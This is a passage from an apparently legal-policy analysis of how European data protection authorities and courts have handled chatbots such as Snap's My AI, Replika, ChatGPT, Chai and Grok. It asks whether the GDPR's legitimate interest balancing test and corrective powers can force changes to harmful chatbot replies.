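Snap said the rating was a mistake. A senior executive said in a witness statement that meetings in the days before the launch had settled on "medium", but that staff had recorded this wrongly and copied the error into three more versions. The ICO accepted this explanation, though it noted some inconsistency in Snap's account and remarked that an important error had survived four rounds of a process Snap called rigorous.

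Snap may well have been telling the truth. But the case gives other companies a reason to write "medium" even when they privately believe the risk is high, because that one "high" entry exposed Snap to an allegation that it had broken Article 36.

#### Whether the chatbot behaved differently

The clearest changes were to the notices and parental controls around the chatbot. In December 2023 Snap revised the notice that people see on first use and advised teenagers to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer. Parents could see whether their child used My AI, and Snap later let them switch it off.

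A few measures in the fifth assessment do concern the replies. My AI refuses to write essays, and Snap sends OpenAI the user's age group so that the model gives teenagers suitable answers on subjects such as alcohol. But Snap had told the ICO in July 2023, before the preliminary notice, that it was already telling OpenAI whether a user's stated age was between 13 and 17. The investigation may have led Snap to improve this safeguard, but it can't have been why Snap introduced it.

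The ICO does not report testing My AI's replies before or after. In the test Hesse described, My AI recommended cocktails to a supposed 14-year-old, which is the same subject Snap had given as an example. If the test took place after Snap introduced the safeguard, the safeguard did not work in that case.

In its closing statement, the ICO (2024) called the case a "warning shot for industry" and promised to keep monitoring My AI. Snap had to do much more paperwork, and teenagers got a better notice. But the case contains no evidence that the chatbot became less likely to make teenagers lonely, a risk Snap had documented.

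### Ireland's supervision of AI, 2021 to 2025

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is their lead authority under the GDPR. The commission's September 2026 review of its AI work, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, describes a voluntary arrangement, separate from formal inquiries, in which the commission discusses products with companies before launch and tries to influence their design.

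The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that it dealt with about 180 AI products and services over the five years and read thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents. It names eleven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and X, none of which specialises in companion chatbots. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, reports that AI now accounts for a quarter of the authority's engagement with companies, and that generative AI makes up 79% of that work.

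Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. The most common subject was transparency, which came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Companies relied on notices that were hard to find, did not address users, or belonged to features that people never opened. Some deliberately withheld information, for instance because fraudsters might evade a detection system they knew about. The authority told companies that informing people after processing their data does not make up for failing to inform them beforehand.

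The review's other main concern was how companies use legitimate interest to justify training. Its observations on legal basis run to seven pages, the most of any topic, compared with two for children. None of its six topic headings covers how a model's replies affect the people who read them.

#### What companies changed

Some changes were minor. Etsy, an online marketplace, responded to concerns about its chatbot by adding a link to its help centre and mentioning retention periods in its privacy policy, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

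The case most like Snap's is the Irish authority's review of OpenAI's impact assessment for ChatGPT Agent, a feature that carries out tasks for the user. Unlike the ICO, the Irish authority saw the assessment before the launch, and it asked for a technical demonstration. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), OpenAI gave users clearer information before the feature went live in the EU in July 2025. The reported improvement in Snap's case was also to what users were told about the product.

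The changes to training went further. In 2024 Meta paused its plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts, then went ahead the following year. Euronews (2025) attributes the pause to an order from the Irish authority. Meta and LinkedIn both had to improve transparency, use less data and protect under-18s better. The authority has not approved either company's processing.

X was less cooperative, although it had given the authority its impact assessment and its legitimate interest assessment while developing the chatbot Grok. In the summer of 2024, after finding problems with the promised safeguards, the authority went to court to stop X from training Grok on its European users' public posts. It had never used that power before, according to IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report*. In 2025, it opened a formal inquiry into the training.

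The biggest concession came on 4 December 2026, when the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had given up plans to train their models on private messages that AI agents read on a user's behalf (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). The authority considered these plans incompatible with the GDPR. Some of the companies also promised not to train on sensitive data.

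These cases show that an authority can change a company's plans without a fine or a judgment. Commissioner Dale Sunderland told a Dublin conference in May 2026 that companies had mostly accepted the recommendations (Law Society of Ireland, *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'*, 2026). However, all the changes concern which data companies use or what they tell people about that use. They may have prevented real harm to privacy, but none was meant to make a chatbot safer for someone who is suicidal or deluded.

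### How much an assessment can restrain a provider

Recording a harm can matter later, even if nothing changes at the time. Snap has recorded that teenagers may become isolated by relying on My AI. If researchers showed this was happening, Snap could hardly call it unforeseeable, and an authority could ask why Snap had considered its measures sufficient. A provider that had not recorded the risk would have to explain why it overlooked something Snap identified in 2023.

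All this depends on the provider's honesty and on an authority asking for the document. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 295 staff and 16,160 new cases in areas from hospitals to direct marketing. The authority also looks for problems itself. According to Arthur Cox, it had 498 supervision engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, and the companies started only 43% of them. The provider of a small companion app outside Ireland may never hear from any authority unless someone complains.

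Some companies may not write an assessment at all. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* reports that the Irish authority opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether Google should have done one before training its model PaLM 2. The DPO Centre's *The DPIA* (2026) reports that the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million, partly for failing to assess the risks to children before January 2025. Reddit also could not show a lawful basis for processing the data of under-13s, so it is unclear how much of the fine was for the missing assessment.

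To use the assessment against harmful replies, an authority could go further than the ICO did and refuse to accept a rating of "low" or "medium" for psychological harm unless the provider supplied test results, such as the share of bad replies in crisis conversations and a comparison with memory on and off. The authority would only have to show that the provider had guessed at a risk it could have measured, not that the chatbot had hurt anyone or that users' interests outweighed the provider's. Such a guess is much closer to the High Court's idea of a failed assessment.

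A regulator could also check whether the measures described in an impact assessment exist and work. Snap told the ICO that My AI would answer teenagers suitably about alcohol, and anyone with a test account can try this. If the replies are unsuitable, Snap's risk rating depends on a safeguard that does not work, and the assessment no longer meets the required standard.

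## How authorities and courts have applied the test to chatbots

Data protection authorities have acted against chatbots since early 2023, in the first case mainly because of what the chatbot wrote. Later cases have mostly concerned narrower questions, such as whether the company had named a legal basis or asked for consent to use sensitive data. A Belgian decision of November 2026 comes closest to testing whether the legitimate interest test can restrain harmful chatbot behaviour, because the authority applied the balancing test to an app that trains on its users' conversations.

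### Replika in Italy

Replika lets users create a virtual friend that can act as a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Its American owner, Luka Inc., said minors could not use it but did not check anyone's age. A new user only had to give a name, an email address and a gender.

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, which in effect blocked its app, Replika. The main reason was children's exposure to sexual content, according to *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023), a complaint to the Belgian authority about a similar app. The Garante cited tests in which Replika gave children "completely inappropriate responses" for their stage of development, and it saw risks for vulnerable people as well as minors. It also objected that Luka's privacy notice was too vague for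 anyone to tell which legal basis covered which processing.

The block may have changed how the chatbot behaved. *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, by SAICC, the group behind the Belgian complaint, reports that Luka provisionally banned erotic role-play after the decision. Luka may also have had other reasons for the ban, but this is probably the clearest example of a data protection measure altering a chatbot's replies. The Garante imposed the block without weighing Luka's interests against its users', because it could not establish that Luka was relying on legitimate interest.

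The final decision came more than two years later, on 10 April 2025. According to the Garante's *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025, the authority fined Luka €5 million and ordered it to comply with the GDPR. The Garante found that on the day of the block Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy notice and had no age checks. It also found several flaws in the age check Luka had since introduced.

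*AI* (Dissent, 2025), a post on the blog PogoWasRight, lists the GDPR articles involved. They cover the general principles, the legal basis, transparency, the controller's responsibility and data protection by design, the duty to build safeguards into a service from the start. Data protection by design might have let the Garante examine the chatbot's replies, but none of the failings it announced concerns those replies. The 2025 findings would have posed little risk to a company with named legal bases, a proper privacy notice and working age checks, however its chatbot treated a lonely adult.

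Luka challenged the decision in court, and the case was pending when the Garante announced the fine. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains the model behind Replika. It asked for the company's risk assessments, what kinds of data it uses, how it protects the data and whether it anonymises the data. An inquiry into training is more likely to reach the balancing test, since providers usually rely on legitimate interest to train their models. But the questions the Garante announced are about protecting data, and it would have to widen them to consider whether training makes users more dependent.

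### ChatGPT in Italy

The Garante blocked ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, eight weeks after it blocked Replika. One of its reasons was that OpenAI had no "appropriate legal basis" for collecting personal data to train its models. In April it set conditions for lifting the block. OpenAI had to publish a notice for users and non-users, let people correct or erase their data, and ask Italian users their age. It also had to stop relying on contract for training and choose consent or legitimate interest instead. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of that month.

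The condition on legal basis supports the claim because it stopped OpenAI from relying on contract to avoid the balancing test for training. It did not cover generating replies, for which OpenAI still relies on contract.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024), the grounds included training on users' data in 2023 without first identifying an adequate legal basis and not informing people properly. Gülen's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024) adds that OpenAI had failed to report a March 2023 security breach and to verify users' ages adequately.

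The first ground is about timing. A company has to choose its legal basis before it starts processing personal data, so OpenAI could lose on this point even if legitimate interest would have justified the training. The Garante therefore did not need to decide the outcome of the balancing test. Harm to users mattered only indirectly, through the lack of age checks, which are partly meant to keep children away from unsuitable replies.

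OpenAI challenged the fine, and the Court of Rome annulled it in March 2026. The conditions the Garante imposed in April 2023 have had a more lasting effect than the fine, although the regulator took two weeks to impose them and another twenty months to decide on the fine.

### The complaint against Chai

Dewitte and De Ketelaere filed their complaint against Chai Research Corp., the American company that runs the app Chai, on 15 April 2023. The Belgian press had recently reported the death of the man who had confided in Eliza, a chatbot on the app.

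Chai lets people build and share chatbots. A user gives the bot a name, a welcome message and a description of the scene, and fills in a "memory" that sets its style of speech and its attitude to the user. Dewitte and De Ketelaere could not see inside the app, but it appeared to send these settings to a language model with every message, along with earlier conversations and whatever the user had shared. If so, the replies depended heavily on data about the person receiving them, and any harm the replies caused would be a consequence of processing that data. Chai also ranked its most popular bots by user engagement and average conversation length.

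A co-founder had said in an October 2022 interview that Chai had about 100,000 daily users and processed 300 million messages a month, or roughly 100 messages a day per daily user. He also said that the audience was mostly teenagers, although the app stores rated Chai for people over 17. When the complainants told a chatbot that they were 13, its sexual conversation did not change. According to SAICC, another founder admitted on Reddit that the company had not thought about privacy.

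#### The legal argument

Chai's privacy policy listed legitimate interests, contract, consent and legal obligations as legal bases, without saying which applied to which processing. Dewitte and De Ketelaere argued that Chai had no valid legal basis. The consent window appeared only on iPhones and did not offer a free and specific choice, and Chai had not shown that the processing was necessary for a contract. The privacy policy also did not report the result of any balancing test to support relying on legitimate interest.

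That last point is weaker than it looks, because the GDPR does not require a company to publish its balancing test. Chai might have had one on file, although a company that had not thought about privacy probably would not have.

The complaint discussed the harm in another part, on Chai's failure to assess risks. Dewitte and De Ketelaere argued that the risks went beyond intrusions into privacy, and relied on recital 75, as the EDPB later did in its opinion on AI models. They pointed to the suicide and to a fix, introduced by Chai after the press coverage, that was supposed to direct users to a helpline. When journalists tested it, the app still produced very harmful content about suicide. They wrote that a proper assessment would have involved psychologists as well as engineers, and ideally some of the app's users, including minors.

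The argument that every company must carry out an impact assessment, whatever the risk, goes further than the text of the GDPR. It was also unnecessary in Chai's case, because the company's new technology and vulnerable users would normally have been enough to require one.

So even the complaint that followed a death did not argue that the harm made Chai fail the balancing test. That was a natural choice in 2023, because nobody could tell whether Chai was relying on legitimate interest. The SAICC group made its most direct argument about harm in a second complaint, under Belgian law on the safety of products and services. It argued that Chai did not protect users adequately against physical and mental harm, and it did not have to show that the harm came from the use of personal data.

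#### What the complainants asked for

Dewitte and De Ketelaere asked the Belgian authority to restrict the processing, permanently or at least temporarily, to order Chai to comply, and to set a fine that reflected the risks, particularly to minors. They did not ask for specific changes to the chatbot's replies, though a restriction would have stopped the app in Belgium.

Chai had no office in the EU, so the joint procedure for cross-border cases did not apply and the Belgian authority could act alone, but only within Belgium. The complainants had seen this problem in Italy, which had just blocked Replika and ChatGPT while both remained available elsewhere, and they urged the authority to ask the EDPB for an opinion. The EDPB issued an opinion in December 2024, but at Ireland's request and on AI models in general.

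Investigating such a company is hard. Belgium's Autorité de protection des données explains in its *Rapport annuel 2025* that its inspectors can in principle act only on Belgian territory. Cases against companies outside the EU take a lot of work and may produce no result, and sometimes the inspectors struggle even to find out who runs a website. At the end of 2025, the authority had 16 inspectors to handle every kind of data protection case.

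While investigating a mobile chat app that used large language models, the inspectors persuaded the American company responsible to make changes to protect privacy and to appoint a representative in the EU. The authority did not name the app or describe the changes.

### The Belgian decision of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 the Belgian authority, the Autorité de protection des données, published a decision on an app for creating personalised chatbots, again without naming the app. According to its announcement, *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, the complainants alleged that the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data to train and run its chatbots.

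Chai fits this description, but so does Character.AI, and the authority has identified neither the company nor the complainants. Treating the decision as the answer to the 2023 complaint would therefore be a guess. The decision is important either way, because the app is the kind that causes most concern.

#### Ordinary chats

The authority divided the conversations into ordinary and sensitive data. It accepted that the company could rely on legitimate interest to train its model on the ordinary data. The company wanted to make its chatbots' answers more coherent and the exchanges more relevant, and the authority found the training necessary for this. It also found that chatbot users can reasonably expect such training and that the company had several safeguards to protect their rights.

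The Belgian authority found that chatbot users can expect the company to train on what they write. This is a setback for the claim that the legitimate interest test can restrain harmful chatbot behaviour, and it is more generous to the company than the CJEU was about product improvement in the Facebook case. Users know that the company receives their messages, but many probably don't think about it training on them.

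In accepting legitimate interest, the authority cited the company's purpose, users' expectations and the safeguards. Its announcement did not mention psychological harm, dependence or suicide, and nothing it has announced suggests that harm carried any weight. It also announced no finding on the legal basis for producing replies, though the complainants had objected to running the chatbots as well as training them.

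The Belgian authority accepted a fairly narrow interest in training a model to give more coherent answers. A company that trained its chatbots to keep people talking, and judged them by the length of their conversations as Chai's ranking did, could not simply cite that decision. It would have to defend a weaker interest, with measures that address the risk of dependence.

#### Sensitive chats

The company needed explicit consent to use sensitive data and did not have it. The authority also found that the company had not been open enough about how it used ordinary and sensitive data, both for running the chatbots and for training. The company corrected its privacy policy for ordinary data during the proceedings.

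Taking that into account, the authority reprimanded the company but did not fine it. The company has four months to bring its training on sensitive data, and what it tells users about this, into line with the GDPR. If it misses the deadline, it has to pay €1,000 a day for each of the two breaches, or €730,000 for a full year. The parties had 30 days to appeal, so the decision was not yet final in early December 2026.

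Real conversations can mix the two kinds of data. Someone may complain about work for ten minutes and then mention her antidepressants. Under the Facebook ruling, one such remark can bring the whole conversation under Article 9. The company could try to filter out sensitive chats before training, but the filtering would itself involve processing health data. Asking every user for explicit consent may be the simplest solution. Passing the legitimate interest test would then matter much less in practice, because the company would need consent from anyone who might mention something sensitive.

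Neither solution would make the chatbots safer. A consent screen leaves the model as it is. Filtering would keep conversations about depression and self-harm out of the training data, which protects people's privacy but also means that the model learns nothing from the conversations in which its answers matter most. (Whether it would have learned to answer them well is another question.)

### Training on public posts

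Meta and X both wanted to train their models on what people had posted on their social networks. The objections concerned people's control over their posts. The harm a trained model might do to the people who talk to it hardly came up.

In 2024 noyb, a campaign group based in Vienna, argued in complaints to the Belgian authority and others that Meta had no legitimate interest that outweighed people's own interests. Meta planned to use the data of more than 400 million people for "artificial intelligence" without saying what the systems were for, and it could not undo the training afterwards. The lack of a stated purpose is an objection at the first step of the test, and the inability to undo training matters at the balancing step. noyb also alleged breaches of about a dozen GDPR articles, including those on sensitive data and the right to object.

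Meta paused, added safeguards and tried again in 2025. On 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to begin, the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused to stop it. Besides the points in Meta's favour described earlier, the court accepted that the training was necessary. Meta needed very large amounts of data, which nobody could reliably anonymise in full, and the court saw no milder means that would work equally well. It did not follow the CJEU's suggestion in the tennis case that a company could ask people first. Asking is realistic with a few hundred thousand tennis players, but training only on the posts of people who agreed would produce a different model.

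The ruling came in urgent proceedings, so the court assessed the law provisionally. In August 2025, the Schleswig higher regional court rejected another application, from a Dutch foundation, because the matter was no longer urgent. Neither case settles whether the training was lawful, but they show that a challenge to training has to come early, because courts are reluctant to halt something that has already started. Evidence that a model harms its users normally appears only after the company has trained and released it, so urgent applications like these are a poor way to use such evidence.

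The case against X's chatbot Grok began in a similar way. According to Belga's *Data protection body files complaint against X over AI chatbot training*, noyb complained in eight European countries in August 2024 that X was feeding the data of more than 60 million European users into Grok by default. The Irish authority had already gone to court, and that action ended when X promised not to train Grok on the posts it had collected from Europeans between May and August 2024. The formal inquiry that the authority opened in 2025 also concerns public posts, so it is about the people whose data went into Grok and has little to do with Grok's behaviour towards its users.

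### Replies about named people

Harm from chatbot replies has been much more prominent when the reply was about a real person. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and gone to prison for 21 years. The story did correctly give the number and sex of his children and his home town.

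noyb based the complaint on the accuracy principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. This was a sensible choice. Under the balancing test, OpenAI could have pointed to the benefits of ChatGPT for everyone else and to its warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. Under the accuracy principle, noyb mainly had to show that the story was false. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output, adjust the model so that it stopped producing such results, and pay a fine.

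The request by noyb to adjust the model is exactly the kind of remedy hoped for from the legitimate interest test, and it required no balancing. But the accuracy principle doesn't help a user who has become dependent on a chatbot, or whose delusion it has encouraged, unless the chatbot also says something false about that user. In the example of the remembered fear, even a false statement might not help the woman. If the chatbot tells her that her neighbours have taken her parcel, the false statement is about the neighbours, and they would be the ones to complain.

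The inquiries into Grok's images could lead to a ruling on the balancing test. Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, many of which appeared publicly on X. In February 2026 the Irish data protection authority opened an inquiry into X's European company. It is examining whether the company had a legal basis, built in data protection from the start and carried out an impact assessment. The UK's ICO opened an investigation the same month.

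The women in these photographs are in the same position as the teacher in the earlier example, so X could realistically rely only on legitimate interest. It is hard to imagine an interest that would outweigh theirs. An authority could find against X on the balancing test alone and state explicitly that the harm came from what the model produced. But X had already restricted the feature in January, after a public outcry and pressure from governments and other regulators.

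A finding of this kind would establish that a model's output can tip the balance. A companion chatbot's provider could still argue that its case is different, because the finding would concern an image of the person harmed, who never agreed to anything, whereas a companion chatbot's user regularly chooses to talk to it and is harmed by the conversation.

### The pattern in the cases

| Case | Legal grounds | Did harm from replies carry weight? | Result |
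|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy, February 2023 | Risks to children, unclear legal basis | Yes, it was the main reason | Block |
| Replika, Italy, April 2025 | No legal basis identified, poor notice, no age checks | Not in the announced findings | €5 million fine and order to comply, challenged in court |
| ChatGPT, Italy, December 2024 | No legal basis identified for training, poor notice, unreported breach, weak age checks | Only indirectly, through age checks | €15 million fine, annulled in March 2026 |
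| Meta's training, Cologne, May 2025 | Legitimate interest accepted provisionally | No | Court refused to stop the training |
| Chatbot-building app, Belgium, November 2026 | Legitimate interest accepted for ordinary chats; no explicit consent for sensitive ones, poor notice | Not in the announced reasons | Reprimand and order to comply, open to appeal |
| False murder story, Norway, March 2025 | Inaccurate personal data | Yes, in the complaint | Complaint to the authority |
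| Grok's images, Ireland and UK, February 2026 | Legal basis, design, impact assessment | Yes, it prompted the inquiries | Inquiries opened |

None of these authorities or courts has found that harmful replies tipped the balance against a provider. The Cologne Regional Court came close when it doubted that the balance would favour Snap, given how young My AI's users are, but that case was about advertising.

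The balance is the last question in the test, and most of the cases ended before anyone reached it. Luka and OpenAI lost because they had not identified a legal basis in time. In the Belgian case, the lack of consent for processing sensitive data was enough to establish a breach. An authority that finds a breach of this kind does not have to make the harder argument about psychology. According to Belgium's Autorité de protection des données, the main problems its inspectors found in AI cases in 2025 came less from AI itself than from ordinary GDPR duties that are harder to meet with AI.

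These early failures are easy to correct, however. A provider can name its legal bases, rewrite its notice and add a consent screen, and most large providers have now done at least the first two. The next authority to investigate one of them may have only the balance left to examine. The same inspectors reported that companies relying on legitimate interest often could not show that they had carried out and documented a balancing test. They also criticised impact assessments that did not consider a system's possible negative effects. An authority could use either finding to ask about harm.

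When authorities or courts reached the balancing stage, in Belgium and in the Meta case, the provider won on ordinary data. That makes a win for users look less likely, but harm from replies does not appear to have been argued in either case, so the claim went untested. Timing also helps to explain this. The Garante judged Replika as it was in February 2023 and ChatGPT largely as it was that year, and the Chai complaint dates from April 2023. The evidence of harm then consisted mainly of news reports and screenshots. The randomised trials of warmer models and OpenAI's figures on users in crisis all appeared in 2025 or later.

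Somebody also has to bring the case. In June 2025 the Belgian authority dismissed several complaints from noyb as an abuse of rights, because the group had chosen its targets in advance and told the complainants what to complain about. An appeal court in Brussels has been even stricter. The Austrian authority disagreed, and the dispute went to the EDPB for a binding decision. If the Belgian view prevails, a campaign group that suspects a companion app of harming people could not recruit users to complain about it. Users would have to decide to complain on their own, which is unlikely if they are deeply attached to a chatbot or believe its false claims about the neighbours. Dewitte and De Ketelaere avoided this problem by complaining in their own names.

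## What a finding of unlawful processing can force a company to do

If an authority found that a chatbot's harmful replies tipped the balance against the provider, the provider would have to end the infringement, but it could do so without making the chatbot safe. The changes required would depend on which powers the authority used.

### An authority's powers

Article 58(2) of the GDPR (consolidated text on EUR-Lex) lists ten corrective powers. Two of them, on data breaches and certification, matter little here. The other eight could affect a companion chatbot as follows.

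| Power | Possible use against a companion chatbot | Can it change the replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about planned processing | Advise against a new memory feature | Only if the provider takes the advice |
| Reprimand | Put a past breach on record | No |
| Order to honour a person's request | Make the provider delete one user's data | For that user, if memories go |
| Order to comply | Require anything from a new notice to a redesigned memory feature | Yes, depending on its wording |
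| Temporary or permanent limit or ban | Stop training on chats, switch off memory or close the service | Yes |
| Order to erase data | Delete chats, stored memories or possibly the model | Yes, for memory; less certain for the model |
| Fine | Make the breach expensive | Not directly |
| Suspension of data transfers abroad | Cut off a service that runs on servers outside the EU | Only by closing it |

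The order to comply is the most flexible. An authority may tell a company to bring its processing into line with the GDPR "in a specified manner and within a specified period". It could therefore require that memories about a user's state of mind expire after a few weeks. It would have a weaker case for ordering the provider to answer suicidal users better, unless it could show that the bad answers came from the way the provider used the users' data.

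An authority that gave such an order would also have to check the replies. The Dutch authority tested nine friendship or mental health apps in 2025, according to *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend*, an article by SOMI, a Dutch foundation that is suing Snap. The authority found features that could encourage addictive use, and chatbots that offered little or no referral to professional help in a crisis.

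Fines for processing without a legal basis, or for ignoring an authority's order, can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, an authority must consider the damage people suffered, what the company did to reduce it and what the company gained. Evidence of psychological harm can therefore increase a fine even when the violation is something else, such as a missing legal basis. But a fine leaves the company to decide what to change, and it can be small. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, €158,000.

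The Garante also ordered corrective measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026) does not list Article 6, on legal bases, among the GDPR articles the company breached. The breaches concerned matters such as notices, protective default settings and a late impact assessment. An automatically generated news brief, DoNews' *意大利对Character.AI运营方罚15.8万欧元* (2026), says the company had to repair its age checks, stop banned minors from registering again and make minors' profiles private by default. If that is right, the company could comply without changing what its characters say to adults.

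### From a new privacy notice to leaving the market

The provider of a companion chatbot might rely on legitimate interest both to store memories and to train its model for longer conversations. An authority could find that the harm to users outweighs the provider's interest in each practice, and order the provider to comply within three months.

The cheapest response is for the provider to rewrite its privacy notice. That alone wouldn't make up for a failed balancing test, but it is enough where an authority has objected only to the notice.

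Next, the provider can ask for consent, which removes the balancing test. It should normally still offer the chatbot to people who refuse, because consent is hardly freely given if access depends on it. Refusing consent for memory makes a real difference, since the chatbot no longer draws on the person's earlier conversations. Refusing consent for training makes almost no difference to that person, because even with their chats left out, they still talk to a model that other users' chats have made harder to stop using.

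The provider can also add age checks. Children's interests weigh most heavily in the test, so excluding children shifts the balance in the provider's favour. Effective checks would protect the children they keep out, but a lonely adult would get the same replies as before.

Dropping memory, or the tuning that encourages longer use, is the first of these responses to change the chatbot's replies for every user. Memory is technically easy to switch off, but it may be what a companion app's customers pay for. To undo the tuning, the provider has to go back to an earlier version of the model or train a new one, and it probably loses revenue as conversations get shorter.

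Output filters are harder to get right. A filter has to detect a delusion before it can stop a chatbot from reinforcing it, and one that blocks too much will cut off people who need to talk. Retraining changes the model itself and costs more, especially for a small firm that rents its model from someone else.

Finally, the provider can withdraw from the country. For a large company this would normally be the most expensive option, but one country may be worth very little to a foreign app. When the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, SecurityWeek reported that the company complained the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue over the period concerned. That implies revenue of a little over €750,000, which might not pay for much safety engineering.

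A provider can often comply by adding consent or age checks, without retraining its model, because an authority's measures must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate. If the infringement was the lack of a legal basis, valid consent supplies one. An authority that also ordered retraining would have to explain to a court what infringement remained.

If the authority had also found the processing unfair, obtaining users' consent would not remove the need to change the chatbot's replies, because the fairness principle would still apply. An authority that wants the replies to change therefore has good reason to rely on fairness as well as the balancing test, and to specify in its order how the provider must comply.

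### When unlawful training affects the finished model

An order about future training does not affect a model the provider has already trained. According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, an authority can order a company to erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. If that is impossible, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if this is proportionate. The authority can consider the risks to people, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, the technical and financial feasibility, and whether retraining would remedy the infringement.

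Deleting the model would end its behaviour. But the provider could train a replacement for the same purpose on chats from users who had consented, and the replacement might encourage just as much dependence.

Whether unlawful training also makes the later use of a model unlawful depends on which of three scenarios applies.

1. **The same company trains and runs the model, and the model still contains personal data.** If an authority orders the company to delete the data, it can't go on using them. Otherwise the effect depends on the case, including whether training and running the model serve separate purposes. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training should count against it in that second balancing test. The EDPB gives no comparable example for contract, the basis that providers mostly claim for replies.
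2. **Another company runs the model, which still contains personal data.** This is the position of a companion app built on a supplier's model. The app's provider should have checked whether the supplier trained the model lawfully, for instance by looking at where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. A public ruling against a large supplier could therefore cause trouble for every app built on its model, because none of them could claim not to know.
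3. **The company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** As explained earlier, the unlawful training should then not affect later use. An authority can still take measures against the original training. It's doubtful whether these could include deleting the model, since the power to order erasure in Article 58(2) covers personal data and an anonymous model contains none.

The second scenario has little to do with harm to the users of small companion apps, although it looks like the best way to reach those apps. The EDPB tells authorities that how thorough the app provider's check should have been depends partly on the risks to the people whose data trained the model. Those people are a different group from the users who now confide in the app. If the supplier used only lawful data, the scenario has no effect, however manipulative the model is.

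National law can be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data that a company has processed in breach of data protection rules.

### One lead authority, or none

When a provider has its main establishment in an EU country and processes data across borders, that country's authority leads the case. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the EDPB issues a binding decision. This normally takes up to one or two months, plus two weeks if the EDPB can't reach a two-thirds majority. The lead authority then has a month to issue the final decision.

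Those steps take at most about five months if the lead authority refers the dispute promptly, but the GDPR sets no deadline for the investigation that comes before them. The company then has to apply the final decision in all its EU establishments.

In exceptional circumstances, another authority can act faster under Article 66, which allows it to take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can also ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which is due within two weeks. An authority that learned of several suicides linked to a chatbot could use Article 66 to block the app in its own country while the lead authority investigated.

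A lead authority may have emergency powers under national law. When Ireland's authority went to court over Grok's training data, it used a law that lets it seek the suspension of processing when people's rights are in urgent danger. According to the lawyers Kelly and O'Shea, the authority said no lead authority had taken such a step before.

Companies can then appeal. National Law Review's *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts* (2026) explains that they used to have to challenge the national authority's decision in a national court, which decided whether to involve the CJEU. On 10 February 2026, the CJEU held that a company can also challenge the EDPB's binding decision directly. The ruling came in a case brought by WhatsApp, which is contesting a €225 million fine, as IITR's *International Privacy News* (2026) reports. More than four years after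 the 2021 fine, the CJEU sent the case back to a lower EU court to decide whether WhatsApp had infringed the GDPR at all, while a parallel case continued in Ireland.

A provider with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, even if it appoints an EU representative, as such companies generally must. Any national authority can act against it alone, as Italy's, the Garante, did when it blocked Replika. According to a later Garante decision, that urgent measure was based on possible breaches, so the Garante did not have to establish an infringement first.

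This system is faster for acting against a small foreign app, but each authority has to repeat the work in its own country. If the provider later sets up a main establishment in Dublin, the Irish authority becomes the lead for its cross-border processing.

### Damages and injunctions

Users can also go to court themselves. Article 82 gives anyone who has suffered material or non-material damage from an infringement a right to compensation. The CJEU set out the conditions in 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, which had used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings. The claimant has to show an infringement, damage and a causal link between them, but the damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. The CJEU has since added that compensation must make good the damage and may not punish the company.

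In 2025, in a case against the German bank Quirin, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage if the person proves that the infringement caused them.

Someone distressed by a chatbot can show damage fairly easily, but proving causation is difficult. If the infringement was training on chats without a legal basis, the user would have to show that this training caused the distress, and perhaps that lawful training would not have. A successful claim makes harmful replies more expensive for the provider but doesn't oblige it to change them.

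The CJEU held in the Quirin case that national law may let people obtain a court order against future unlawful processing, although the GDPR itself gives them no right to one. In the Netherlands, the foundation Offlimits, which fights online sexual abuse, obtained such an order against Grok in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026*. Offlimits had proved that on 9 March, weeks after new safeguards were introduced, Grok still turned a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing.

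The judge held that generating such images without consent breaches the GDPR, and did not apply the three-step legitimate interest test. xAI, the company behind Grok, argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool, but the judge found that xAI was the right party to prevent them because it controls what Grok can do. xAI and its co-defendants also argued that they could not technically guarantee full compliance. The judge prohibited the images anyway, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million, and left xAI to work out how to comply. The judgment came seven weeks after Offlimits first wrote to the companies.

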